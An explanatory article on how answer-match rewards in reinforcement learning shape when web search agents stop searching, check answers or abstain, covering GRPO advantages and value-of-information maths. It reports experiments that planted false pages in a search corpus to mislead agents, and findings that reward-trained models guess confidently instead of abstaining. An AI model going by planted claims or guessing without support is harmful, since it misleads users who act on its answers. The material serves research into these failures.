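# How answer-match rewards teach web research agents when to stop searching

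## How a search agent is trained on matching answers

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by writing search queries, reading the results, and deciding whether to search again or answer. Earlier retrieval systems searched once and wrote an answer from the results. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes agentic search as search in which the model itself determines when, where and how to search. Developers often teach this by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many questions, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in the better-scoring attempts more likely. The usual rule only compares the final answer with a stored reference answer. Does this reward teach an agent to stop at the first plausible answer instead of checking it against further evidence?

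Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, recorded several agents trying to find the year in which the man William Flannery worked for as an architect entered publishing. The answer requires two facts, or "hops": Flannery worked for William Randolph Hearst, and Hearst entered publishing in 1887. Yang and colleagues had added eight pages to the searchable collection that gave the year as 1890, and had left the true Wikipedia articles in place. An agent called Search-R1 searched for Flannery, received three of the planted pages, and answered 1890 after that single search. A second agent, which Yang and colleagues had trained to look past such pages, also saw the planted claim, but it then ran two more searches for Hearst by name, found the Hearst article, and answered 1887.

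The choice is ordinary, though the eight planted pages make this case extreme. After one search, the agent has a candidate answer, and another search could confirm it or show that it is wrong.

### The training loop

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents both the agent and a training method of the same name. The method has become the reference version of the recipe.

1. The model receives a prompt with the question and some instructions: reason first, search if knowledge is missing, and answer directly once no more outside knowledge is needed. The prompt adds that the model may search as many times as it wants.
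2. The model writes its reasoning, then either a search query or an answer, each enclosed in special markers. Generation pauses at the closing marker.
3. If the model wrote a query, software outside the model runs the search and pastes the top three passages into the text. The model continues from there, with everything so far in view.
4. The cycle repeats. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a line telling it to rethink, and that attempt uses up one of its allowed actions.
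5. When an answer block appears, the software extracts the answer and compares it with the reference. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0.

A rollout is one complete attempt, from the first token to the final answer or a cut-off. Jin and colleagues kept the prompt minimal, with no instructions to reflect or verify, because they wanted to see which habits training alone would produce. They also gave no reward for correct formatting and trained no separate model to judge quality. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to a model with only 0.8 billion parameters. They state that each rollout gets one score and intermediate steps get none. The search that found the Hearst article would therefore earn no separate reward, only the score for the final answer.

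*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a study of agents that can decline to answer, describes leading search agents as still mostly trained on a binary score for the final answer, sometimes after supervised training on examples.

A rollout contains the reasoning, queries and answer that the model wrote, along with the passages that the search engine returned. Training adjusts the model only on the tokens it wrote and masks the retrieved ones, leaving them out of the loss (the quantity that training minimises). Jayadas and colleagues write that without the mask, the model would learn to predict corpus text that it did not generate. When Jin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model both ways, masking raised its average exact-match score over seven benchmarks from 0.343 to 0.431.

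In the Flannery question, the mask covers the planted sentence about 1890, but not the "1890" that Search-R1 then wrote in its answer block or the marker that opened the block. So if a rollout scores well, training reinforces both copying a claim from a passage and answering at that moment.

Many of these studies turn scores into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question it samples a group of rollouts, often five, and compares each one's score with the others in the group. Rollouts that beat the group average become more likely and those below it less likely, by an amount that depends on the spread of scores. (Jin and colleagues used an older algorithm, PPO, by default, in which a second network estimates the expected score, and tested GRPO beside it.)

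### What counts as a match

Exact match (EM) is the strictest score in common use. It gives 1 if the answer, after some light cleaning, equals one of the reference answers, and 0 otherwise. *SQuAD* (2016), the reading-comprehension benchmark whose definitions later work follows, ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper that uses the same metrics, also lists lower-casing and the removal of extra spaces. After cleaning, "1887." matches "1887", but "in 1887" does not.

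Token-F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Let precision $P$ be the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, and recall $R$ the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

with a score of 0 if they share no word. If there are several references, the best score counts. "In 1887" has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so it earns 2/3. For a question whose reference is "William Randolph Hearst", the answer "Hearst" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, and earns 1/2. "1890" earns 0 against "1887" under either score.

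*ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used token-F1 as the reward, but gave 0.1 to a rollout with no matching words if its format was correct. *DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) also used token-F1, but gave malformed rollouts a penalty of 1.

Word matching can mark correct answers wrong, even when people wrote them. In *SQuAD*, one person's answers scored against those of others reached 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, and most mismatches came from inessential phrases. Jin and colleagues report a more severe case. Their agent was asked to name Weezer's debut album and answered "Weezer". The passage it had read describes the album as self-titled and often called "The Blue Album". The reference answer was "The Blue Album", so the agent scored 0. Token-F1 would also have given 0, because the two answers share no words.

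A third option is to let another language model grade the answer. Chen and colleagues did this for evaluation, though not for training. Their grader, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, received the question, the list of reference answers and the agent's answer, and had to give a rationale and then a verdict of correct or incorrect. An answer counted as correct if it meant the same as a reference answer. On HotpotQA, a set of two-hop questions, one of their 7-billion-parameter agents scored 43.5% by exact match and 63.6% by this grader. A 20-point gap would make exact match a very noisy training signal.

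All three scores have the same limitation for the stopping problem, though, because each depends only on the final answer and the reference. Chen and colleagues' grader never received the searches. An agent that guessed 1887 without searching would earn the same mark as the one that read the Hearst article.

### Stopping and being cut off

In this setup, the model decides when to stop searching. Each time results come back, it can write another query or open an answer block, which ends the search. *To Answer or to Abstain* describes this process as a series of retrievals followed by a final output, which is either an answer or a refusal such as "not enough information". The Search-R1 prompt doesn't offer refusal as an option, so the model chooses between searching again and giving an answer.

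A rollout can also end because it hits a limit. Jin and colleagues allowed four actions. Jayadas and colleagues allowed 10 turns and 8,192 tokens, and found that rollouts rarely hit the turn limit during training but often hit the token limit in the early stages. The prompt may not tell the model about the limit. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a study of rewards for retrieval, told its agent in the prompt that it could search as often as it wanted, but the software enforced a limit of four model turns.

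One unaltered question in *EchoSpec* shows the difference between deciding to stop and running out of searches. The agents had to find where the composer of the song "A House Is Not a Motel" died. The composer was Arthur Lee of the band Love, but a search for Arthur Lee's death brings up a British politician of the same name. Two agents made a bad decision to stop when they accepted the politician's biography and answered with the English village where he died. Search-R1 sent four overlapping queries and used up its allowance without answering. Its run was an aborted rollout, meaning one that ends without an answer that can be scored. All three agents got the question wrong, but someone comparing only search counts would wrongly conclude that Search-R1 was the most persistent.

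### Searches, tool calls, turns and steps

Studies measure persistence by counting search calls, tool calls or turns. A search call is one query sent to the search tool. A tool call is one use of any tool, such as searching or opening a page. A turn is one model output followed by a tool's response.

In Search-R1 these coincide, because search is the only tool and each call carries one query. They differ in agents with more complex tools. Zheng and colleagues' agent has separate tools for searching and browsing, and one search request can hold several queries. The interface in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* also accepts a list of queries, but the software ran only the first and reported the rest as ignored, so a count of queries written would exceed the count of queries run.

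The successful Flannery rollout used three queries: one on Flannery, one on Hearst's biography, and one on Hearst's entry into publishing. The first column below gives the rollout's actual counts. The other two columns give counts for invented variants that send the same queries through a richer interface.

| Count | One query per call | Both Hearst queries in one call | The same, then opening the Flannery and Hearst articles together |
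|---|---|---|---|
| Search calls | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tool calls | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Turns | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Model outputs, including the answer | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Measured by turns, the agent in the middle column did a third less work than the first, although both sent the same queries. The third agent took as many turns as the first and read two whole articles.

Some papers use "step" for a round of reasoning and action inside a rollout. Others use it for one update of the model during training, as when Jin and colleagues train for 500 steps. A chart of searches against steps usually has training updates on its horizontal axis. The limit on searches can also be unclear. Jin and colleagues' pseudocode allows four actions, including the answer, which leaves room for three searches. But in one of the rollouts they print, the agent searches four times and then answers.

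### What corroboration is

None of these counts shows whether the agent checked anything. Corroboration means testing a candidate answer against further evidence that could show it is wrong, ideally from an independent source. Repeating the Flannery query would not qualify, because it would probably return the same pages. Reading the other five planted pages would not qualify either, because all eight repeat the same claim. The Hearst article does qualify, because it could have contradicted 1890 and did.

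Some searches look like checks but can't refute the answer. Another *EchoSpec* question asked who wrote a song performed by Brandi Carlile, and the planted pages named Tim Hanseroth instead of the true writer, Phil Hanseroth. Search-R1 ran a second search for "Tim Hanseroth", found that he writes songs for Carlile, and gave his name. The search would have returned the same result whether or not he wrote this song.

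The same test casts doubt on an example that Jin and colleagues offer as self-verification. Their agent had to name the city and state where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. Its first search identified Britney Spears, its second found that she was born in McComb, Mississippi, and its third looked up the location of McComb. A page about the town could at most have corrected the state, and could hardly have shown that Spears was born somewhere else. Zheng and colleagues print a rollout in which the agent finds the right answer with its first tool call and then verifies it before answering. Both examples show that an agent trained on final answers can keep searching after it has found an answer, but they are hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens.

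Two-hop questions make it even harder to tell whether a search is a check. An agent with no candidate answer must look up Hearst to finish the question, but an agent that has already found 1890 may send the same query to check that answer. To tell which happened, one has to look at what the agent had read before it sent the query.

### The questions and the corpus

Most of this training uses a few public question sets. Natural Questions is single-hop, meaning one passage normally holds the answer. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) has 113,000 question-answer pairs based on Wikipedia that require several supporting documents. MuSiQue has questions of two to four hops. Jin and colleagues trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA together, and Chen and colleagues trained on 19,938 questions from MuSiQue alone. The mix matters because an agent that has found a good passage for a single-hop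 question only has to check it, whereas harder questions can require more searching to get any answer at all.

The "web" in these experiments is usually a copy of English Wikipedia from 2018, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A retrieval model compares the query with every passage and returns the closest three or five. The collection never changes, the same query gives the same results, and a search costs almost nothing.

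Zheng and colleagues object that this setting assumes the needed information is always somewhere in the collection. On the live web, it may be missing or out of date, and the pages around it are noisy. They trained against a real search engine instead, and the problems they report explain why few others do. A single round of sampling could send about 4,096 search and page requests at once, search providers limited the request rate, and some websites blocked the crawler or returned irrelevant content. They also stored search results for reuse, for example for seven days, so some searches returned saved results instead of live ones. *LiteResearcher* (2026) describes live training as too slow and unstable to scale, and replaces the live web with a local collection of web pages that has its own search and browsing tools.

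Neither paper claims that a Wikipedia index reproduces what a deployed agent meets. *EchoSpec*, which relies on such an index, notes that the live web adds shifting rankings, pages written to game those rankings, and compromised sources. It also points out that clean question sets never set a claim that many pages repeat against one that has evidence behind it, so an agent can do well in training without having to tell the two apart.

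## What one more search is worth under an answer-match reward

An agent with a candidate answer can submit it or search again. Under exact match, the expected score of each choice is the probability that it ends in a match, so the reward favours the choice with the higher probability. The agent may not learn to make that choice, because training can fail to find the behaviour with the highest expected score.

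### A free search never lowers the expected score

Let $p$ be the probability that the candidate matches. Stopping pays $p$. Now suppose the agent searches again at no cost, always keeps a right candidate, and manages to replace a wrong one with the right answer with probability $q$. Its expected score becomes

$$p + (1-p)\,q.$$

The expected gain over stopping is $(1-p)q$, and all of it comes from rollouts where the candidate is wrong and the search leads to the right answer. If the candidate is right, confirming it leaves the score at 1. Discovering that the candidate is wrong doesn't raise the score by itself either, because an agent that finds no replacement scores 0 whether or not it submits the wrong answer.

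That formula assumes that a search never talks the agent out of a right answer. For an ideal reasoner the result holds without the assumption. Suppose the search can return results $e_1, e_2, \dots$ and the agent is considering answers $a_1, a_2, \dots$. If it answers now, it picks the answer with the highest probability of matching. That probability is the average of what it would be after each possible result, so answering now pays

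$$\max_j \sum_k \Pr(e_k)\,\Pr(a_j \text{ matches} \mid e_k).$$

If it searches first, it can pick the best answer separately for each result, which pays

$$\sum_k \Pr(e_k)\,\max_j \Pr(a_j \text{ matches} \mid e_k).$$

The second quantity is never smaller than the first. The searching agent could always ignore the result and give the same answer as the agent that stopped, which would earn the same expected reward. Choosing the best answer for each result does at least as well. The two quantities are equal when the same answer is best whatever the search returns.

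This is a special case of a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the two formulas differ only in whether one averages or maximises first. Torsell (2024) finds closely related arguments in a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson and in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, as described in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. The theorem holds for any payoff that depends on the choice and the facts, so it also covers token-F1 if expected F1 replaces the probability of a match.

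In the Flannery question, an agent has read that Hearst entered publishing in 1890 and could look up Hearst himself. A free search raises the expected score if the article might give another year and the agent would then rightly change its answer. If nothing in the article could change the answer, the expected score is the same whether the agent searches or stops, so exact match gives it no reason to search only for confirmation. In neither case does an ideal reasoner have a reason to refuse a free search.

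The possible gain from another search also has an upper limit. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) distinguishes the expected value of perfect information, which is how much better decisions would be if the truth were known, from the expected value of one realistic observation, such as one more document. It recommends continuing only while the expected value of the observation exceeds its cost. Under exact match, knowing the truth would raise the expected score from $p$, the candidate's chance of being right, to 1, so perfect information is worth $1-p$. If that chance is 97%, the next search can add at most 0.03 to the expected score, which even a small cost can outweigh.

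### Adding a risk of being cut off

Exact match deducts nothing for a search, so an agent will strictly prefer to stop only if something else penalizes searching. The risk of an aborted rollout may do so, because each search uses up turns and tokens, and a rollout aborted at the limit scores 0 even if the agent had already found the right answer.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. If the candidate is wrong, a check detects this with probability 0.8, and the agent then finds the right answer with probability 0.6. The chance of repairing a wrong candidate is therefore $q = 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$. A right candidate always survives the check. The extra search adds a 5% risk of an aborted rollout. Checking now pays

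$$0.95\,\bigl[\,p + 0.48\,(1-p)\,\bigr].$$

If the candidate answer has a 90% chance of being right, stopping gets 900 of 1,000 rollouts right. Checking repairs 48 of the 100 wrong answers, which raises the total to 948, but cut-offs then lose 5% of those, leaving about 901. The expected scores are practically tied, at 0.900 for stopping and 0.901 for checking.

At $p = 0.97$, only 30 of every 1,000 answers are wrong. Checking repairs about 14 of them but loses about 49 right answers to cut-offs, so the average reward is 0.935, compared with 0.970 for stopping. Even a check that repaired every wrong answer would raise the average reward to only 0.95, still less than stopping.

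With a cut-off risk of $c$, checking beats stopping when

$$p < \frac{(1-c)\,q}{c + (1-c)\,q}.$$

For the numbers above, the break-even point is 0.901. It rises to 0.979 if the risk falls from 5% to 1%, and to 1 if there is no risk. So whether the same reward favours stopping can depend on how loose the limits are. It also depends on how reliable first answers are, since a higher $p$ means there are fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to lose.

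The $p$ in these formulas must be the actual match rate, because training averages the scores that rollouts earn, whatever the agent believed when it stopped. An agent that is 97% certain of the planted 1890 has misjudged the case, so the calculation for $p = 0.97$ doesn't justify its decision.

### Where real agents fall short of the ideal

The free-search result depends on assumptions that Skyrms sets out. Looking at something must not change it, as it does in a film Skyrms recalls, where Costello checks that his one match is dry by lighting it. The reasoner must also update its beliefs correctly on what it finds, then choose the best option, and know in advance that it will do both. One of Skyrms's counterexamples is a "compulsive loser" who updates correctly on the evidence but then picks the worst act.

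Language models can fail to update their answers when given new evidence. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) replayed wrong answers that models had given without evidence, presenting them in the conversation as the model's own earlier answer. They then supplied passages containing the right answer, with search turned off. For the open-weight model Nemotron, a confidently worded earlier answer lowered accuracy by 16.1 percentage points compared with supplying the same passages and no earlier answer.

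Their search experiments distinguish several ways a check can fail. When they placed a page with the answer at the top of the first results, the agents often didn't open it. When they put the decisive passage directly into the context, accuracy rose by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron, compared with a neutral passage. But in 19 of the 51 episodes where Nemotron had the decisive passage in its context, it still used up its search budget and returned no answer. These figures don't carry over directly to the worked example, because they come from about 25 selected questions per model, and the 19 episodes reflect up to 20 rounds of tool use, whereas the 5% in the example is the risk from one search. They do suggest that a repair rate of 0.48 may be too high for some agents, and that cut-offs can remain common even when no further search is needed.

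The example also assumes that the agent never drops a right candidate after a check. Even with no cut-off risk, a check at $p = 0.90$ lowers the expected score if it makes the agent drop a right answer for a wrong one more than about 5% of the time. An ideal reasoner would not lose on average, because it would switch only when another answer had become more probable, but an agent that follows whatever it read last could.

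Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?". As they raised the limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19 search turns, its accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search and levelled off after about seven, while its rate of correct abstention on unanswerable questions kept falling. Across nine models, access to search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered correct abstention from 54.7% to 47.7%.

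For these models, searching did harm that the theorem rules out for an ideal reasoner. Exact match on ordinary training questions would not measure this harm, because those questions all have answers. Xie and colleagues had to include unanswerable questions and give credit for abstaining to see it.

### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

So far the agent has always had to answer in the end. Suppose it may also abstain, and let a right answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is zero or more. With the evidence fixed, an answer that has probability $p$ of being right pays

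$$p \cdot 1 - (1-p)\,\lambda = p\,(1+\lambda) - \lambda.$$

This beats abstaining when it is above 0, which means when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the agent should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 83% for a 5-point penalty and 90% for a 9-point penalty. Yang and colleagues derive this rule for their own training reward and note that exact match corresponds to a penalty of $\lambda = 0$. The threshold is then zero, so any guess with some chance of matching is better than abstaining.

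Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reach the same rule by starting from the threshold. They propose telling a model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. Setting $\lambda = t/(1-t)$ in the formula above gives a threshold of exactly $t$. They also prove that if every score is 0 or 1, and abstaining scores 0, then abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer.

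Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because so many tests reward it. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". A birthday picked at random has roughly a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so even that guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know". When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Even with a search tool, a model that finds nothing convincing still has a higher expected score if it guesses than if it says "I don't know".

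Putting a price on wrong answers also changes the value of checking. Go back to the illustrative case of $p = 0.97$, where exact match favoured stopping, and let a wrong answer cost 5 points. The agent still always answers unless it is cut off, and a cut-off still scores 0. Stopping pays $0.97 - 0.03 \times 5 = 0.820$. Checking leaves 1.56% of the answers wrong before cut-offs, and pays

$$0.95\,(0.9844 - 0.0156 \times 5) = 0.861.$$

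The order has reversed, because correcting a wrong answer now gains 6 points, from $-5$ to $+1$, while cutting off a right one still loses only 1.

| Chance that the candidate is right | Exact match: stop | Exact match: check | Wrong answer costs 5: stop | Wrong answer costs 5: check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.802 | −0.800 | 0.061 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.901 | 0.400 | 0.654 |
| 0.97 | 0.970 | 0.935 | 0.820 | 0.861 |
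| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.945 | 0.940 | 0.920 |

The break-even point moves from 0.901 to 0.984. Even with the penalty, an agent that is 99% likely to be right should stop, because resolving the remaining 1% doubt doesn't justify a 5% risk of losing everything. If the agent may abstain when a check shows its candidate is wrong and it can't find a replacement, checking at $p = 0.97$ yields 0.907, since the agent no longer has to submit an answer it knows is wrong.

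With abstention available, even pure confirmation can be worth something. Let a wrong answer cost 19 points, so that the threshold is 95%. An agent whose candidate is 90% likely to be right should abstain. Now let it run the same check for free. If the check finds no problem, the candidate's probability of being right rises to

$$\frac{0.90}{0.90 + 0.10 \times 0.2} \approx 0.978,$$

because the check would have caught most wrong candidates. The agent should now answer. The search contributed no new answer, but it changed the decision from abstaining to answering. Under exact match the agent would have given that answer anyway, so raising its probability from 0.90 to 0.978 earned nothing.

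### Training on exact match removes abstention

Given the zero threshold, training on exact match should eliminate abstention. Yang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B with the Search-R1 recipe on questions that all had answers in the corpus, using a prompt that allowed the agent to abstain. They then measured abstention on separate questions whose evidence they had deleted. To make the deletion thorough, they repeatedly queried the search system with the question, the answer and the key passage, and hid related passages that still contained the answer. They discarded any question whose answer could still be found after four rounds.

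Before training, the model abstained on 47% of these questions. Within 100 steps, that rate fell to between 3% and 14% across three runs with different random seeds.

*To Answer or to Abstain* reports the same pattern on ordinary multi-hop questions. Two agents trained with a binary reward and no unanswerable questions refused to answer 0.5% and 0.2% of the time. They answered 47% and 54% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to nearly all the rest.

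The zero threshold applies only where abstaining scores 0, and in answerable-only training that is every question. When Yang and colleagues included deleted-evidence questions in training and gave 1 point for abstaining on them, abstention didn't collapse to the same extent, even with no penalty for wrong answers. It stood at 31% after reinforcement learning alone, and at 21% in a version of their full method that first trained the agent on examples of careful searching. So the missing penalty is only part of the explanation. The agent also needs to meet questions on which guessing loses to abstaining. (Rewards for abstention bring problems of their own, including agents that refuse almost everything.)

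Yang and colleagues found that every model they tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present, so the original 47% shouldn't be read as a well-judged response to missing evidence. Much of what training removed was fairly indiscriminate refusal, including refusals on questions the model could have answered. An exact-match reward rightly discourages those refusals, but it discourages justified ones just as much.

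The prompt also affects how often an agent abstains. The released Search-R1 agent, whose own prompt doesn't mention abstaining, declined to answer 0.2% of the deleted-evidence questions. Under a prompt that allowed abstention, it declined 36.6% of them, along with 30.2% of the questions with intact evidence. A model trained on exact match under the prompt that allowed abstention ended at 1.4%. A plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning can only suppress behavior that an agent tries during training. Search-R1 had little occasion to abstain during training, so its tendency to abstain partly survived and a different prompt could bring it back.

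The collapse in abstention is strong evidence that training on exact match teaches agents to guess when they would otherwise have declined to answer. But none of this evidence shows that the agents searched less, because an agent could run every search it is allowed, find nothing, and then guess.

### Three claims about the reward

People who criticise answer-match rewards often run together three claims: that the reward ignores corroboration, that it favours stopping, and that it penalises checking.

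An answer-match reward depends only on the final answer, so by definition it gives no credit for corroborating that answer. A further search can still raise the expected score if it might correct the answer, so an agent won't necessarily stop early.

An answer-match reward never favours stopping when searches carry no penalty and the agent reasons ideally. With a 5% risk of being cut off, it favours stopping at $p = 0.97$ but checking at $p = 0.70$. An agent that mishandles new evidence may do better by stopping even without that risk. Anyone who claims that exact match favours stopping therefore has to identify the drawback of searching again and show that it outweighs the benefit, given how often first answers are right.

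A reward penalises checking if it scores a rollout lower for containing a check, even when the final answer is the same. Exact match doesn't do this, but a developer could add such a penalty by deducting points for each search. A cut-off doesn't penalise checking in this sense, because a rollout that searches again and still finishes in time loses nothing. A longer token limit can keep rollouts from losing reward to a cut-off, but it would leave a per-search deduction in place.

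Yang and colleagues write that binary exact-match scoring rewards agents for stopping at the first passage that states an answer. Such an agent does receive full marks if the passage is right, but no more than an agent that went on to verify the answer. The $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ rule can't create a preference between the two, because it compares answering with abstaining once the evidence is fixed and doesn't address whether to gather more evidence first.

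The reward is therefore the same whether the agent runs a purely confirmatory search or stops. Something else must determine whether it searches, such as the model's habits from before training, chance differences between rollouts, or a drawback to searching too small for anyone to have noticed.

### What the user would pay for

A user usually wants more than the highest number of matching answers. A wrong answer can do more harm than no answer, and a user who is about to act on an answer wants to know how well supported it is.

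Suppose an agent answers two kinds of question equally often. Its answers are 97% likely to be right on one kind and 60% on the other, but it states them all in the same tone. Acting on a right answer gains the user 1 point, acting on a wrong one loses 5, and ignoring an answer gains nothing. If the user can't tell the two kinds apart, each answer is 78.5% likely to be right on average, and acting on all of them loses 0.29 points per question. The user would do better to ignore the agent. If the agent also reported how well supported each answer was, the user could act on only the strong ones and gain an average of 0.41 points per question. The exact-match scores are the same in both cases because the answers are the same.

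The free-information theorem also applies to the user. Knowing how good the evidence is can change what the user does, which makes it valuable, and corroboration can provide that knowledge even when the answer stays the same. A user who acts only on answers that are at least 95% likely to be right would ignore the candidate when its probability is 90%, but use it after a check raises that to 97.8%. For this user, the confirmatory search may be the most useful one in the rollout.

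Research on efficient stopping can have the same omission. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026), a study of when Search-R1 could have stopped earlier, counts a "safe early-stop opportunity" whenever the agent proposes another search even though a separate answering model can already produce the reference answer from the passages so far. The study states that this doesn't mean the supporting evidence is complete. By this measure, a search that would have confirmed a lucky answer of 1887 counts as safe to skip.

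Users can't reliably recover the missing information from an answer's wording. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of how language models express doubt, found that models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The strength of the hedging barely separated right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

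## How training turns the payoff into a stopping habit

Exact match scores an answer the same whether or not the agent confirmed it, so any preference between confirmed and unconfirmed answers has to arise in training. Training first converts each rollout's score into an advantage, which sets how strongly an update raises or lowers the probability of the tokens the model wrote. The conversion itself also affects what the model learns.

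### One advantage for every search in a rollout

GRPO samples $G$ rollouts of the same question, scores them $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and gives rollout $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Take a group of five under exact match. The mean score is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49.

| Rollouts | What they do | Score | Advantage of each |
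|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Search once and answer correctly | 1 | +0.82 |
| 1 | Searches, checks the candidate, and answers correctly | 1 | +0.82 |
| 2 | Search, check the candidate, and answer wrongly | 0 | −1.22 |

Every token the model wrote in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. If the model read the right article in one of the one-search rollouts and guessed in the other, both decisions to stop get +0.82. Each search in the failed rollouts gets −1.22, even if it retrieved the right article and the model then misread it.

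Added up, the one-search rollouts receive +1.63 and the checking rollouts −1.63, so this group pushes the model towards stopping. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, prove a general version of this sum. They state it for rollouts that retrieved a page containing the answer, but the algebra holds for any division of a group into two parts. If a share $s$ of the rollouts checked, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, and $\Delta$ is the accuracy of the checking rollouts minus that of the others, then

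$$\sum_{\text{checked}} A_i = \frac{G\,s\,(1-s)}{\sigma}\,\Delta.$$

Here $s = 0.6$ and $\Delta = 1/3 - 1$, which gives −1.63 again. The total credit for checking always has the same sign as the difference in accuracy. A lucky guess earns as much as a careful correct answer, but if guesses are wrong more often, they earn less over many groups. Uniform credit makes learning noisy but doesn't necessarily push it in the wrong direction.

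An agent may search again to check because its first search went badly, which would make checking look worse than it is. Liu and colleagues caution that their identity concerns sums of advantages, not the full update. An update raises the probability of one choice and lowers that of the alternatives at the same point in the rollout. After a bad first search, stopping and checking will both tend to score poorly. Over many rollouts, those shared losses cancel, leaving the difference between the two choices.

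When checks only confirm, $\Delta$ is zero on average, so the reward doesn't consistently encourage or discourage them. Chance can still shift the habit in either direction. Jayadas and colleagues use GRPO with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which favours whatever that model already did.

Two studies estimate how much credit training misassigns. Liu and colleagues studied a 3-billion-parameter agent trained with the Search-R1 recipe. Of its search tokens up to the first retrieved page that contained the answer, between 38% and 51% were in rollouts that later answered wrongly. In *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) pooled the documents retrieved by all the successful rollouts on a question, and counted a penalised search as likely correct if every document it returned was in that pool. By that measure, 43.97% of a 7-billion-parameter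 model's penalised searches were likely correct, with a higher share in the early rounds. Both measures are proxies, since a page can contain the answer string without supporting the answer.

Liu and colleagues also found that training can raise accuracy while reducing how often the retrieved passages support the agent's correct answers. Exact match rose on all seven of their benchmarks. But on Bamboogle, a set of 125 multi-hop questions, the share of correct answers for which any retrieved passage contained the answer fell from 84.0% to 42.9%. On MuSiQue it fell from 88.3% to 71.8%. The agent was increasingly answering from memory, and correct answers from memory still earn the full exact-match reward. Averaged over all seven benchmarks, however, the share rose slightly, from 75.0% to 76.9%.

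### Groups without a signal and penalties without a size

If all the rollouts in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. In the Flannery question, five rollouts that all answered 1890 would produce no update that steers the agent away from the planted pages. Yang and colleagues note this case in a proof. Five correct answers would produce no update either, whether the agent had guessed them or checked them.

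If each rollout is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability that all five are right or all five are wrong is $p^5 + (1-p)^5$. This happens in 9% of groups at $p = 0.6$ and 86% at $p = 0.97$. Questions that an agent nearly always gets right on its first try therefore contribute few updates.

Yang and colleagues tried to recover a signal by also sampling rollouts on the unaltered collection and including their average in the comparison. Five rollouts that all answered 1890 would then get negative advantages, as long as the agent did better without the planted pages. The change didn't help much. With eight planted pages, agents trained this way switched from the right answer to the false one on 31.5% of questions, compared with 28.9% for agents trained without the change.

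Dividing by the standard deviation creates a different problem, because it can cancel the size of a penalty. Suppose none of the $G$ rollouts is right, $k$ of them abstain and score 0, and the rest answer wrongly and score $-\lambda$. The mean and the standard deviation are then both proportional to $\lambda$, which drops out of the advantage. Yang and colleagues show that each abstention gets

$$+\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}$$

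and each wrong answer gets

$$-\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

In a group with two abstentions and three wrong answers, standard GRPO gives each abstention an advantage of +1.22 and each wrong answer −0.82, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.1 points or 5. With a penalty of 0.1, an ideal agent should answer whenever it is more than 9% likely to be right. But when Yang and colleagues trained with that penalty and standard GRPO, abstention on answerable questions rose to between 61% and 79% within 50 steps.

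The same cancellation affects checking. If two groups each have four right answers and one failure, the right answers get +0.5 and the failure gets −2, whether the failure is a wrong answer with a 5-point penalty or a rollout that hit the limit and scored 0. The penalty made checking worthwhile in the earlier example because a wrong answer then scored lower than a cut-off. Normalisation preserves that difference only in groups with both kinds of failure, so a developer who adds a penalty to encourage checking may see much less effect than they would expect from the payoff.

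To fix this, Yang and colleagues subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In their runs with reinforcement learning alone, abstention on questions with deleted evidence then rose steadily with the penalty, from 31.3% at $\lambda = 0$ to 44.9% at $\lambda = 0.2$, while accuracy on the unaltered collection fell from 24.7% to 20.9%.

### Averaging over the length of a rollout

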